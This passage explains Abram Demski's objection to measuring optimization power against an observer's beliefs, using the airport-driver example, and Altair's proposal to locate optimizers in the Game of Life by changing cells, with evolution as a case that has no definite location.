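Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, identified a problem with taking p from an observer's beliefs. He used Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but is confident they will arrive.

The natural baseline is a friend who turns at random. If there are ten junctions with three choices at each, and only one route reaches the airport in time, the friend scores log₂ 3¹⁰, or 15.8 bits. But the visitor thinks they will probably arrive on time whichever way the friend turns, because the friend knows the way. If the visitor is 95% sure of arriving on time, using the visitor's beliefs as p gives the friend a score of 0.07 bits.

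To get the larger score, the visitor has to forget that the driver is trying to reach the airport but keep every other belief about the car, the roads and the city. Demski pointed out that this requires drawing a boundary around the agent, and suspected that any general algorithm for doing so would need some kind of agency detector. He concluded that the measure is better for checking an agent we have already located than for finding one. This weakens Yudkowsky's hope of using high scores as evidence of an optimizer, at least when p comes from beliefs that already account for the optimizer.

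Relative entropy and the gain in expected utility use the same p, so the objection applies to them too. Measures over plans don't need p, but someone still has to know whose plans to list.

Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* suggests that the cell changes used to test robustness in the Game of Life can also help locate an optimizer. If changing certain cells makes the optimization disappear, the optimizer is probably in those cells. The test can mislead, because changing a blank cell might launch a pattern that flies across the board and destroys the optimizer. Altair hoped that changing one cell at a time would prevent most of these cases.

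If the optimizer occupies a definite place, as the robot does, this could supply the boundary that Demski asked for. Evolution has no such place. Altair noted that if someone destroyed all life in any one square mile of the Earth's surface, the surrounding life would eventually refill it, so no small region contains the optimizer and there is no obvious part to remove.
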